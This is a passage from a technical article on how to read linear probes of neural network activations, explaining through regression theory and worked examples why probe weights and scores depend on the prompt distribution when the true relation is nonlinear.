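# Interpreting the weights and accuracy of linear probes when the linear model is wrong

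## What a linear probe is and what people read from it

A linear probe is a statistical model that predicts a property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes when processing it. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get its prediction. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use probes to find out whether those numbers carry information about properties such as the truth of a sentence or the location of a city. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method under this name for image classifiers, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points of a network without disturbing it.

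### From activations to a fitted probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of d numbers, called its activation, h. In the usual architecture, h is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The coordinates of h are not labeled with meanings such as "latitude".

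Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) illustrate the whole procedure in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, with the latitude and longitude of each. They ran every name through models of the Llama-2 family, where d is between 4,096 and 8,192, and saved the activation of the name's last token at each layer. Each layer therefore has a list of pairs (h, y), where h is the activation and y is the latitude or longitude. They set some pairs aside and, without changing the network, fitted the weights w on the rest so that the weighted sum w·h was close to y. (Most probes also have an intercept b, so the prediction is b + w·h.) They then compared the probe's predictions for the pairs they had set aside with the true coordinates.

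The held-out pairs matter because a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples. A study that also has to choose a layer or a probe setting needs a third set of examples for that choice. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) split 4,997 Twitter questions, each labelled rhetorical or not, into 3,200 for fitting, 797 for choosing and 1,000 for the final score. Here y is 1 or 0, and π, the share of positive labels, is about 0.47.

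A few quantities come up in almost every probing study:

- Squared loss is (y − b − w·h)². Minimising its average over the examples is least squares, or linear regression. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) fits a probe this way to a numerical score for how hard a question is.
- Logistic loss is for 0/1 labels. The sum s = b + w·h becomes a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the cost is −log p if y = 1 and −log(1 − p) if y = 0.
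- A ridge penalty adds λ‖w‖², a cost on the squared length of w, to either loss. It steadies the fit, but it may also shrink or rotate w, as *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) warns, which matters to anyone who wants to use w as a direction.
- The covariance Σ is a d × d table. Its entry for coordinates j and k is the average product of their deviations from their means. The within-class covariance Σ_W takes the deviations from the mean of the example's own class.
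- The difference of means δ is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Many researchers use δ itself as the weight vector and fit nothing further.
- R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of y. A perfect prediction gets 1, and always predicting the mean gets 0.
- Accuracy is the share of examples that get the right label once a threshold turns the probe's output into yes or no.
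- AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A coin flip gets 0.5. Only the order of the scores counts, so no threshold is needed.

Researchers draw three different conclusions from a fitted probe. The first is that the property can be predicted from h. The second is that w gives the direction in which the network represents the property. The third and strongest is that the network uses that direction to produce its output.

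### The score as evidence that h predicts the property

The modest conclusion rests on the held-out score alone. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's forecast of a real-world event would turn out correct. For two frozen models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, they fitted the probes on 11,835 answers and tested them on 2,960 others. The input was the model's activations over the prompt and its written reasoning, pooled across tokens and cut off before the final answer. The probes' probabilities matched the actual rate of correct answers much better than the confidence the models expressed in words. That result is enough for someone who only wants better-calibrated forecasts, regardless of where in the activations the signal sits or whether the model uses it.

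In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, the same method applied to the same model, the largest one, gave an R² of 0.91 for the names of places around the world but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

A good score need not reflect anything the network has learned. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the random layers alone cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) also notes that people have loosely described good scores as showing the "quality" of a representation, its "readability" or the "extractability" of the information, often without defining these terms.

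### The weight vector as the direction of the property

The weights w form a vector of d numbers, so they define a direction in the space of activations, and w·h measures how far h lies along that direction. Gurnee and Tegmark projected the activations of held-out places onto the probe's directions for latitude and longitude, which produced a recognisable map of the world. They concluded that the models have learned linear representations of space and time. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) likewise concludes that difficulty "exists as a linear direction" in a model's activations.

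Such statements rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

A good score may not justify inferring a direction, and Gurnee and Tegmark raise the best objection to their own map. The network might have one direction per country, active for places in that country and silent otherwise, and no coordinates. Multiplying each country's direction by that country's latitude and adding the results would then give a latitude probe that puts every place at the centre of its country. That is a fairly good map, but all of its geography comes from the labels. To test this, they withheld whole countries from the fitting data. Their error measure for a place is the share of other places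 whose predictions land closer to its true location than its own prediction does, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was withheld. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the probe picks up something the model has learned. "Weak" seems right because, as they note, features that group places in ways that ignore borders could produce the same result.

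Yao and colleagues trained one probe on the Twitter questions and another on questions from Reddit. Each worked tolerably on the other's data, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8, but the cosine between the two weight vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was only about 0.2 to 0.4. When both probes ranked the same examples, the top fifths of the two rankings often had very little in common. The Reddit probe gave higher scores to long arguments held together by rhetorical questions, while the Twitter probe gave higher scores to short quips. Even on a single dataset, δ and the weights from logistic regression had a cosine mostly below 0.7. If several directions predict the label about as well, we cannot tell from a good score which of them is the direction of the property, or whether the property has a single direction at all.

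### The direction as something the network uses

A linear probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the features the probe picks up, because information can sit in h in an easily readable form while every later layer ignores it. Belinkov finds that early probing work already drew the most ambitious conclusion, reasoning that a complex probe might compute the property by itself, but a linear one is too simple to do that and so must be picking up features the network uses. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation, which probes can show, from its use, which takes an intervention to show.

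The common intervention is steering, adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and seeing how its output changes. The results are sometimes encouraging. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, steering a small mathematics model towards "easier" raised its accuracy on a standard set of problems, and steering it towards "harder" lowered it.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle in which it combines given numbers to reach a target and backtracks out of dead ends. By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94, a score high enough that people would usually speak of a "correctness direction". The researchers then steered the model with the probes' weight vectors, with differences of means, and with vectors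 optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. None of these consistently improved the model's reasoning. The study covers only one tiny model on one task, and perhaps no single added vector can fix a search that has gone wrong.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the weights of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how well they align with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. The top 100 of each ranking had 12 features in common. Chance would give fewer than one, so the probe's weights carry some information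 about what drives the output, but not much. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds that in vision models that count objects, some parts of the middle layers influence the count although probes read them poorly. Even when a property can be both detected and steered, the direction that detects it best is generally not the one that steers it best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found this for truthfulness and sentiment in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

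### The assumption that the true relation is linear

There is a more basic problem, and it arises before any question of use. Textbooks on regression explain what a coefficient means on the assumption that the conditional mean m(h) = E[y|h], the average target among inputs with activation h, is itself linear:

m(h) = b + w·h.

For a 0/1 label, m(h) is the probability that the label is 1. If the linear model is correct, w_j is the amount by which the average target changes when coordinate j goes up by one and the others stay fixed. This amount is the same everywhere in activation space, a different sample of inputs would give the same w up to sampling error, and whatever the probe fails to predict is noise.

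If m(h) is curved, no w has these properties, because the rate at which m changes varies with h. The fitted w is a compromise between these rates (for least squares, it gives the best linear approximation to m over the inputs in the sample). For example, suppose h is a single coordinate and the target is y = h². If h is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best line is flat and R² is zero, although h determines y exactly. If h is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the slope is 1, even though the relation between h and y is the same.

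Training a network does not ensure that m(h) is linear for whatever label a researcher chooses. Alain and Bengio pointed out that training pushes only the last layer of a classifier towards linear separability, and only for the classes the network has to tell apart. In earlier layers, separability arises "as a by-product". Similarly, according to Lee and colleagues, the theorems that derive linear structure in language models from next-token training cover only the final layer, whereas probes tend to work best in the middle layers. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a theory of why linear readouts succeed in deep networks, based on constraints in their architecture. Even if this theory is right, a researcher would still have to show that it covers the chosen label.

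A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the labels are defined. Lee and colleagues recount a case in which researchers probed a network trained on records of the board game Othello for the colour of the piece on each square. Linear probes got 62% to 75% right. When the researchers changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy at one middle layer rose to 99%. The same survey lists features that seem to have no single direction, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A linear probe for the number of the day, with Monday as 1 and Sunday as 7, has to project that circle onto a line.

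But m(h) may be close to linear in a particular case. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by replacing the linear probe with a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which raised R² for places around the world only from 0.911 to 0.926. This is decent evidence that the linear probe loses little predictive power. However, the small network could also fail to capture some curvature, and the probe's slope could be badly wrong for some places even if the loss in R² over all places is small.

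A high held-out score supports the claim that h predicts the property even if m(h) is not linear, because the score measures the probe's performance on that kind of data. A low score doesn't rule the claim out, since a linear probe can score poorly when y = h², even though h determines y. Claims about direction require an account of what w estimates when there is no true w. Claims that the model uses the property would require an intervention even if m(h) were linear, because m(h) describes how labels vary with activations, not what later layers do with those activations.

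## What least squares estimates when the true relation is not linear

Least squares returns a weight vector for any set of activations and targets, even if no linear function is correct. As the number of examples grows, the weights normally converge to fixed values. These values can be defined exactly without assuming that the true relation is linear.

### The population target

Imagine that the examples never run out. A researcher who probes for the truth of sentences might write a template and keep generating sentences from it, each with an activation h and a target y. Statisticians call this endless supply the population, and E[·] is an average over it. Least squares on the population looks for the b and w that minimise

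E[(y − b − w·h)²].

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b and each of the d weights is zero. Setting the derivative for b to zero gives

E[y − b − w·h] = 0, and so b = E[y] − w·E[h].

The derivatives for the weights give one equation for each coordinate j:

E[h_j(y − b − w·h)] = 0.

These are the normal equations. The first means that the prediction errors average to zero. Together with the first, the others mean that the errors are uncorrelated with every coordinate of h. Substituting the formula for b into them gives Cov(h, y) = Σw, where Cov(h, y) is the list of the d covariances between a coordinate and the target. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives

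w = Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y).

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, each weight is the covariance of its coordinate with y, divided by the coordinate's variance. Otherwise, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corrects for the correlations between coordinates. *The Truth about Linear Regression* (Shalizi, 2024) describes this step as "de-correlating" the inputs.

The derivation doesn't use the shape of m(h) or assume normal distributions or errors of constant size. Shalizi calls the use of a linear function "a choice, not a hypothesis". According to *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018), defining w requires finite variances and an invertible Σ, meaning that no coordinate is an exact linear combination of the others. The target y can be a latitude, a count, a difficulty rating or a 0/1 label. For a 0/1 label, a sloping line eventually goes below 0 or above 1, where it can't be a probability, but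 the definition of w is the same.

The condition on Σ can fail in a neural network. Many networks use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of an activation vector's coordinates from each coordinate. Right after this subtraction the coordinates sum to zero, so each one is minus the sum of the rest and Σ has no inverse. Adding the same constant to every weight then changes no prediction. Hansen's textbook *Econometrics* covers the general case, in which the normal equations have many solutions that all give the same predictions. The best linear approximation is still unique, but w is not, so reading w as a direction requires a further rule for choosing one solution, such as taking the shortest.

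The least squares w exists for almost any population, but it isn't necessarily informative. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, define a quantity for as many distributions as possible and then ask for which of them it is worth examining. Berk and colleagues also consider the objection that one should improve a wrong model until it is right. They reply that searching through transformations and extra terms until the fit looks good can invalidate the statistics computed afterwards, and that the simple form may be worth keeping for interpretation. The second reply applies to probes, because a researcher who wants a direction has a reason to fit a linear function even when a curved one would predict better.

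### Fitting y and fitting m(h) give the same answer

A probe is fitted to individual targets y, which scatter around m(h). Among inputs with the same activation h, y averages to m(h) by definition, so E[h_j y] = E[h_j m(h)] for every coordinate j. Cov(h, y) therefore equals Cov(h, m(h)), and the formula for w gives the same weights whether the targets are y or m(h).

The squared error leads to the same conclusion. Newey (2007), in lecture notes on nonlinear econometrics, splits it in two:

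E[(y − b − w·h)²] = E[(y − m(h))²] + E[(m(h) − b − w·h)²].

There is no cross term because y − m(h) averages to zero at each h. The first term on the right doesn't involve b or w, so minimising the left side is the same as minimising the second term. If a researcher could somehow replace every 0/1 label with the true probability of a 1 at that activation, the population weights would stay exactly as they were. (A fit to a finite sample would usually become steadier, since the labels would no longer scatter.)

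So least squares finds the linear function closest to m(h), measured by average squared distance. Hansen writes this average as an integral that weights the squared distance at each point by the density of inputs there. The linear function may be far from m(h) in a region with few inputs, because errors there add almost nothing to the average. If nine tenths of a probing dataset are short factual statements and one tenth are long arguments, the fit mostly reflects m(h) in the region where the short statements lie.

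### Linear part, nonlinearity and noise

Every target can now be written as a sum of three parts:

y = (b + w·h) + η(h) + ε.

The first part is the best linear approximation. The second, η(h) = m(h) − b − w·h, is the nonlinearity, the part of the conditional mean that the linear function misses. The third, ε = y − m(h), is the noise. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) stresses that this decomposition assumes no model.

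The nonlinearity η(h) and the noise ε both average to zero and are uncorrelated with every coordinate of h. The noise is also uncorrelated with every finite-variance function of h, including squares, products of coordinates, and the nonlinearity itself. The nonlinearity, unless it is zero, is correlated with at least one function of h, because it is a function of h itself. A more flexible probe can therefore recover some of η(h), but no probe can recover any of ε from h.

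Either part may depend on h. For example, with 0/1 labels the noise is usually larger at some activations than at others, and it is smallest where m(h) is close to 0 or 1.

Because the three parts are uncorrelated with one another, their variances add up:

Var(y) = Var(w·h) + Var(η(h)) + Var(ε).

In the population, R² is the first term on the right divided by Var(y). An R² of 0.7 means that nonlinearity and noise together account for 30% of the variance, in unknown proportions. Gurnee and Tegmark compared a linear probe with a small neural network for places around the world. The network's R² was 0.015 higher, so nonlinearity accounts for at least about 1.5% of the variance, if we ignore sampling error. The 7.4% that the network left unexplained is noise plus any nonlinearity it missed.

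Berk and colleagues point out that when m is curved, the probe's error, y − b − w·h, averages to η(h) at each h, rather than to zero as textbooks usually assume for a regression. The probe's predictions are then systematically too high in some regions of activation space and too low in others, and these mistakes cancel only in the overall average. Shalizi warns that they can be arbitrarily large even for the best possible linear predictor.

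Checking whether the errors correlate with the activations can't reveal such mistakes, because the normal equations force those correlations to zero on the data used for the fit. Hansen gives an example with one input x, normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a noiseless target y = x + x². The best line is x + 1, and its error is x² − 1, which is completely determined by x but uncorrelated with it. Plotting the error against x makes the parabola visible.

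With thousands of coordinates there is no such simple plot. Buja and colleagues also cite results by Enno Mammen which imply, roughly, that in regressions with many inputs the residuals look the way the fitted model assumes, whatever the true errors are like. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, met a related difficulty when they fitted linear models with a ridge penalty to representations from image-recognition networks, which had far more dimensions than there were examples. They treat the labels as a noiseless linear function of the input and argue that in high dimensions this loses no generality, since noise and misspecification can both enter as one additional "noise" dimension. A part of the label that h doesn't determine can therefore have the same effect on a linear fit as a part that depends on h in a complicated way. With few examples per dimension, it may be impossible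 to tell how the unexplained variance divides between the two.

### When the weights depend on the inputs

The formula for w contains Σ and Cov(h, y), which are both averages over the population. If a researcher draws prompts from a different source, both usually change. But if m is linear, with m(h) = b₀ + w₀·h, the changes cancel. In that case Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, m(h)) = Σw₀, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives w₀, whatever Σ is.

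If m is nonlinear, least squares can't give the same b and w for every distribution of activations. Suppose it did. By the first normal equation, η(h) = m(h) − b − w·h would then average to zero under every distribution. But a nonlinear m lies above the line somewhere, and drawing more of the inputs from that region pushes the average of η(h) above zero, which contradicts the equation. So with m fixed, the coefficients depend on the distribution of h if and only if m is nonlinear.

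This result goes back to White's 1980 economics paper, *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, and Buja and colleagues state it as a proposition in Part I. White also derived standard errors that remain valid when m is curved, but those belong with sampling error. In Part II, Buja and colleagues turn the result into a definition, calling a fitted quantity well-specified if it doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed. The definition also covers other losses and other kinds of targets, so switching to a different probe doesn't avoid the problem.

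When m is curved, the result guarantees only that some pairs of prompt sets will give different weights. Two sets may still give the same slope, as the next example shows.

### The example y = h²

Let h be a single coordinate and let the target be y = h², with no noise. Suppose that the activations in a prompt set follow a normal distribution with mean a and variance 1. We can write h = a + z, where z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

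y = a² + 2az + z².

The covariance of z with 2az is 2a, and its covariance with z² is zero because the normal distribution is symmetric. So Cov(h, y) = 2a, and since the variance of h is 1, the slope is also 2a. The mean of y is a² + 1, so the intercept is a² + 1 − 2a·a = 1 − a².

What the line misses is h² − (1 − a²) − 2ah, which simplifies to z² − 1. This has variance 2 whatever a is. The linear part has variance 4a², and so

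R² = 4a² / (4a² + 2).

| Mean activation a | Slope | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6 | −8 | 0.95 |

The relation between h and y is the same in all three rows. A researcher whose prompts give a = 0 would find that a linear probe can't predict the property from this coordinate. One whose prompts give a = 3 would find a strong positive relation and might report that the network represents the property linearly. With a = −3, R² would again be 0.95, but the slope would be −6, so the probe's direction would be reversed.

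The mean squared error is 2 in every row, so the line for a = 3 doesn't predict y any more closely than the flat line for a = 0. R² is higher only because y varies more when the activations lie far from zero, and most of the additional variation follows the line.

The fit also depends on the spread of the activations. If h has variance s², the slope is still 2a, but the intercept becomes s² − a² and R² becomes 2a²/(2a² + s²). At a = 1, R² is 0.18 when the standard deviation s is 3, and more than 0.99 when s is 0.1. The slope is 2 for all of these prompt sets, so equal slopes across prompt sets do not prove that m is linear.

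### Narrow prompt sets

R² comes so close to 1 for small s because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. When the standard deviation halves, the variance of the linear part falls to a quarter, while the variance of the nonlinearity falls to a sixteenth. Buja and colleagues conclude more generally that misspecification depends on the range of the inputs and may be undetectable over a narrow range with realistic amounts of data.

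Researchers who probe language models often write a few hundred or a few thousand sentences from one template so that little varies except the property of interest. This helps control other differences, but it may also confine the activations to a small region. If a curved probe does no better than a linear one on such a set, the relation is probably close to linear in that region, though it could still bend elsewhere.

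A narrow range of inputs doesn't guarantee a high R² when there is noise. Shalizi generated 100 points from each of three distributions of an input x. The target was always √x plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first distribution was uniform between 0 and 1, the second was normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the third was uniform between 2 and 3. The population slopes work out to about 0.80, 0.72 and 0.32, respectively.

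Shalizi's R² values were 0.92, 0.70 and 0.77. The lowest came from the narrow normal set, even though its line follows the curve very closely. On that set, the variance of the nonlinearity is only about a hundredth of the noise variance, while on the uniform set from 0 to 1 the two variances are almost equal. One line through all 300 points had the highest R², 0.96, but Shalizi notes that it isn't a good approximation anywhere in particular.

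### Two prompt sets and one network

With many coordinates, a curved relation can rotate the weight vector as well as change its length. Take two coordinates that vary independently, each normal with variance 1, and let the target be their product, y = h₁h₂. If their means are a₁ and a₂, the same calculation as before gives the weights (a₂, a₁). Suppose one prompt set has means (3, 0) and another has means (0, 3). A probe fitted to the first set has weights (0, 3), and a probe fitted to the second has weights (3, 0). Each probe has an R² of 0.9 on its own set, yet the cosine between their weight vectors is zero.

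In both kinds of text, m(h) = h₁h₂. Where h₁ is around 3, differences in h₂ change m a lot, while the effects of differences in h₁ average out. In the other set, the roles of h₁ and h₂ are reversed. A researcher who compared only the two probes would probably miss this and conclude that the network represents the property along different directions in the two kinds of text.

Economists have long known a simpler form of this mistake. In another of Hansen's examples, two groups share the conditional mean m(x) = 2x − x²/6, but x has mean 2 in the first group and 4 in the second, with variance 1 in both. The fitted slopes are about 1.33 and 0.67, from which an analyst could wrongly conclude that x affects y differently in the two groups. Berk and colleagues imagine a study in which income and education have the same curved relation for men and women. If education levels are distributed differently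 between the sexes, straight lines fitted separately to each will have different slopes, and an analyst might report that income responds differently to education. They suggest that differences in treatment effects across clinical trials could sometimes have the same cause.

In probing, the researcher has more control over the distribution than an economist usually does, because the researcher writes or selects the prompts. Other choices also change the distribution, such as whether to use the activation of the last token or of every token. These choices don't change the network, so with frozen weights and no randomness in how it runs, a prompt gives the same activation whichever dataset it belongs to.

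So a low cosine between probes from two datasets is weak evidence that the model has two representations. One curved relation sampled in two regions could produce the low cosines between Yao and colleagues' Twitter and Reddit probes. Sampling error could also produce them, because each probe fits thousands of weights to a limited number of examples.

The conditional mean m may also differ between the datasets, because it depends on the prompts and labels as well as the network. The people who label two datasets may apply different standards. Even with identical standards, m can shift because of something that h doesn't record. Shalizi shows this with two inputs x and z, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a target equal to their sum plus a little noise. The regression uses only x. The fitted slope on x was 1.2 when x and z had a correlation of 0.1, and 0.79 when the correlation was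 −0.1. The distribution of x was the same both times and the conditional mean given x was linear both times, but its population slope changed from 1.1 to 0.9.

For a truth probe, the choice of dataset could even reverse the direction of the weights. Suppose an activation records how familiar a statement is but not whether it is true. If the dataset mixes well-known facts with invented falsehoods, familiar statements are mostly true and the probe's weights will point towards familiarity. In a dataset of popular misconceptions and obscure facts, familiar statements are mostly false, so the weights will point the other way, even though the network may process every statement in the same manner.

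Comparing a network before and after further training is harder still, because the training changes the network itself. It may have moved the activations to another part of the same curve or changed how the property relates to h, and we can't tell which from the change in w alone.

To test whether m is the same in both datasets, a researcher can pool them and fit a flexible probe twice, once on h alone and once on h together with a marker for each example's dataset. If m is the same, the marker shouldn't improve predictions on held-out examples. If it does, either m differs or the flexible probe hasn't captured its curvature. Alternatively, the researcher can give more weight to examples in the first dataset whose activations resemble the second's, then refit the linear probe. If the refitted probe's weights match those from the second dataset, the difference in activations is enough to explain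 the original disagreement.

Both tests need regions of activation space where the two datasets overlap. Overlap is easy to check for one coordinate, but Buja and colleagues warn that with many inputs, differences in distribution become so complex that summaries of one variable at a time can miss them almost entirely. If the datasets don't overlap at all, the data can't show whether they follow the same relation, because some curved function always matches both conditional means, each on its own dataset.

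## What a single coefficient means

Researchers sometimes interpret each entry of a weight vector separately, for example when they rank neurons by the size of their weights. In the textbook interpretation, w_j is the change in the average target per unit increase in h_j with the other coordinates fixed. This interpretation fails if m is curved. If y = h₁h₂, raising h₁ by one changes y by h₂, which can be any number.

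Holding the other coordinates fixed is an odd idea for activations. Among a few thousand prompts, we wouldn't expect to find two whose activations match on 4,095 coordinates and differ only on the last one. Buja and colleagues make a similar complaint about social data. They regress homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six characteristics, and the coefficient for the percentage of vacant property is about 4.6. The usual reading compares tracts that differ by one percentage point in vacancy but match on the other five characteristics, including income and minority share. Buja and colleagues call this an "unreal mental scenario".

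A coefficient describes how examples differ from each other, but the usual wording also sounds like a prediction about what would happen if someone changed h_j. The effect of editing an activation can be quite different from the coefficient, even when every relation is linear. In *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*, Vowels (2020) simulated 5,000 cases in which the outcome was a weighted sum of independent inputs plus noise. Regression recovered the true effects closely, giving 0.31 for an effect of 0.3. In a second simulation, the inputs also influenced one another. All the relations were still linear, but regressing the outcome on one of the inputs gave a coefficient of 1.28, when raising that input by one would have raised the outcome by 2.

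### The adjusted coordinate

There is a reading of w_j that doesn't need linearity. Take coordinate j and predict it from all the other coordinates by least squares, with an intercept. Call the residual r_j. It is the part of h_j that no linear function of the other coordinates can predict. Then

w_j = E[r_j y] / E[r_j²].

To see why, write y as b + w·h plus the probe's error, multiply both sides by r_j, and average. The residual r_j averages to zero and is uncorrelated with every coordinate except h_j, so the intercept and all the other weights drop out. The probe's error also drops out, because it is uncorrelated with every coordinate of h and therefore with r_j, which is a linear function of them. This leaves w_j E[r_j h_j], and E[r_j h_j] equals E[r_j²] because h_j is r_j plus a linear function of the other coordinates. Economists call this the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem.

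So each weight in a probe with thousands of coordinates is the slope of a regression on a single variable, r_j, the part of h_j that the other coordinates don't linearly predict. If they predict h_j almost perfectly, r_j is tiny. The weight then describes how the probe's target varies with small deviations of h_j from its usual relation to the other coordinates. Those deviations may have little to do with whatever makes h_j large or small in most prompts.

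### Pairwise slopes

Now draw two examples independently, with adjusted coordinates r_j and r_j′ and targets y and y′. The line through them has slope (y − y′)/(r_j − r_j′). The weight w_j is an average of these slopes over all possible pairs, with each pair weighted by its squared distance:

w_j = E[(r_j − r_j′)² · (y − y′)/(r_j − r_j′)] / E[(r_j − r_j′)²].

One factor of the distance cancels in the numerator, which leaves E[(r_j − r_j′)(y − y′)] = 2E[r_j y]. The denominator is 2E[r_j²], so the ratio is the same as before. Buja and colleagues cite a source that traces the formula to an 1841 article by Jacobi.

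With only one coordinate, adjusting h just subtracts its mean, so we can use h itself. Take three examples with h = 0, 1 and 3, and let y = h², so y = 0, 1 and 9. The three pairs have slopes 1, 3 and 4, and their squared distances in h are 1, 9 and 4. The average slope weighted by squared distance is (1·1 + 9·3 + 4·4)/14, or about 3.14, which equals the least squares slope. The unweighted average is about 2.67. Pairs that are farther apart get more weight because they are more informative about the slope of a line.

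A second coordinate makes the comparisons less intuitive. Suppose that there are four prompts, and that the target is again the square of the first coordinate:

| Prompt | h₁ | h₂ | y = h₁² | r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 16 | 1 |

The best linear prediction of h₁ from h₂ is 1 + h₂, which gives the residuals in the last column. The formula gives w₁ = (4 − 4 + 16)/4 = 4. Four pairs of prompts have different residuals, and the difference is the same size in each pair. Two of these pairs hold h₂ fixed. A and B have a slope of 2, and C and D have a slope of 6. A and D differ in both coordinates and have a slope of 8. B and C have the same h₁ and a slope of 0. They still enter the weight for h₁ because B has a high h₁ for a prompt with h₂ = 0, while C has a low one for a prompt with h₂ = 2.

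Berk and colleagues suggest replacing the textbook wording with "the average ratio of differences" in y over differences in h_j, "linearly adjusted" for the other coordinates. Their wording is clumsier but true for any m.

### Freedman's objection

The statistician David Freedman doubted that such numbers were worth estimating. White's standard errors remain valid when m is curved, but in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (collected in Collier, Sekhon and Stark, 2009), Freedman asked why applied researchers should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter". He thought that if the model is seriously wrong, its parameters are probably meaningless, "except perhaps as descriptive statistics". The essay mainly discusses a model for 0/1 outcomes, so it applies to most probes.

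Buja and colleagues reply that the parameter needs a useful interpretation but isn't wrong in itself, and they offer an interpretation based on pairwise slopes. They argue that a linear fit can still show the overall direction of an association, but accept that there may be no overall direction, as when y = h² and h is spread symmetrically around zero.

Both sides accept that w_j describes a dataset, and the pairwise formula makes that description precise. This is enough for a researcher who wants to summarise how labels vary with activations over a given set of prompts. Freedman's objection still applies to anyone who treats w_j as a property of the network, because a different set of prompts contains different pairs and can give a different w_j.

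### Average rates of change

*Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) shows that w_j is a weighted average of the rates at which m changes with h_j, provided that the average of h_j given the other coordinates is a linear function of them. This holds however nonlinear the target is. Under this condition, r_j averages to zero at every setting of the other coordinates, so w_j depends only on how m changes with h_j within each setting. Settings where h_j varies more get more weight.

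*Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function* (2018) studies a related quantity that weights each setting only by how often it occurs. Within a setting, the rate of change gets the most weight near the average value of h_j and the least at the edges of its range. This is consistent with the larger weight on distant pairs, because the slope between two distant points is the average rate of change between them, and most intervals between distant points cross the middle.

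For normally distributed activations and a smooth m, w is the average of the gradient of m, the vector of its rates of change. This explains two earlier results. For y = h², the rate of change is 2h, which averages to 2a when h has mean a. For y = h₁h₂, the gradient is (h₂, h₁), so the weights are the means (a₂, a₁). Real activations aren't exactly normal, and their coordinates usually aren't guaranteed to have linear relations to each other. When those relations aren't linear, Kunievsky finds that w_j departs from the weighted average in ways that resemble two problems in linear regression, measurement error and omitted variables.

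### Changing the mix of prompts

Brannath and Scharpenberg (2014), in *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specifications*, instead interpret a coefficient in terms of how much the average of y would change if the distribution of the inputs changed. This interpretation doesn't involve slopes between points.

The "mean impact" of a single input x is the largest shift in the average of y that can come from changing how common each value of x is. The change multiplies the share of examples at each value of x by 1 + δ(x), where δ has mean zero, so that the shares still add up to one, and variance 1, which limits the size of the change. The mean impact equals the standard deviation of m(x), the average of y at a given x, so it is zero only if m is constant.

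If δ has to be a linear function of x, the largest shift in the average of y is the absolute slope times the standard deviation of x. The same change in the mix moves the average of x by one standard deviation, so the absolute slope is the shift in the average of y per unit of shift in the average of x. For y = h² with h standard normal, the mean impact is √2, or about 1.41, which comes from giving more weight to both tails. The linear version is zero, because a linear δ that gives more weight to one tail gives less to the other. Brannath and Scharpenberg therefore describe regression coefficients as conservative measures of association.

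With several coordinates, the change in the mix must raise the average of h_j while leaving the average of every other coordinate fixed. For a truth probe, this means favouring some statements over others. Under the linear version of this change, the share of true statements shifts by w_j for each unit that the average of h_j rises. This is a natural reading for people who write prompts, since they can change the mix. But the spread of the other coordinates can still change, and if m is curved, that can move the average of y.

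### A zero weight for the coordinate that matters

Let h₁ be standard normal and let y = h₁². Let the second coordinate be h₂ = h₁² − 1 + e, a noisy copy of y shifted to have mean zero, where e is independent noise with mean zero and variance 2. Because h₁ determines y, h₂ adds no information about y once we know h₁.

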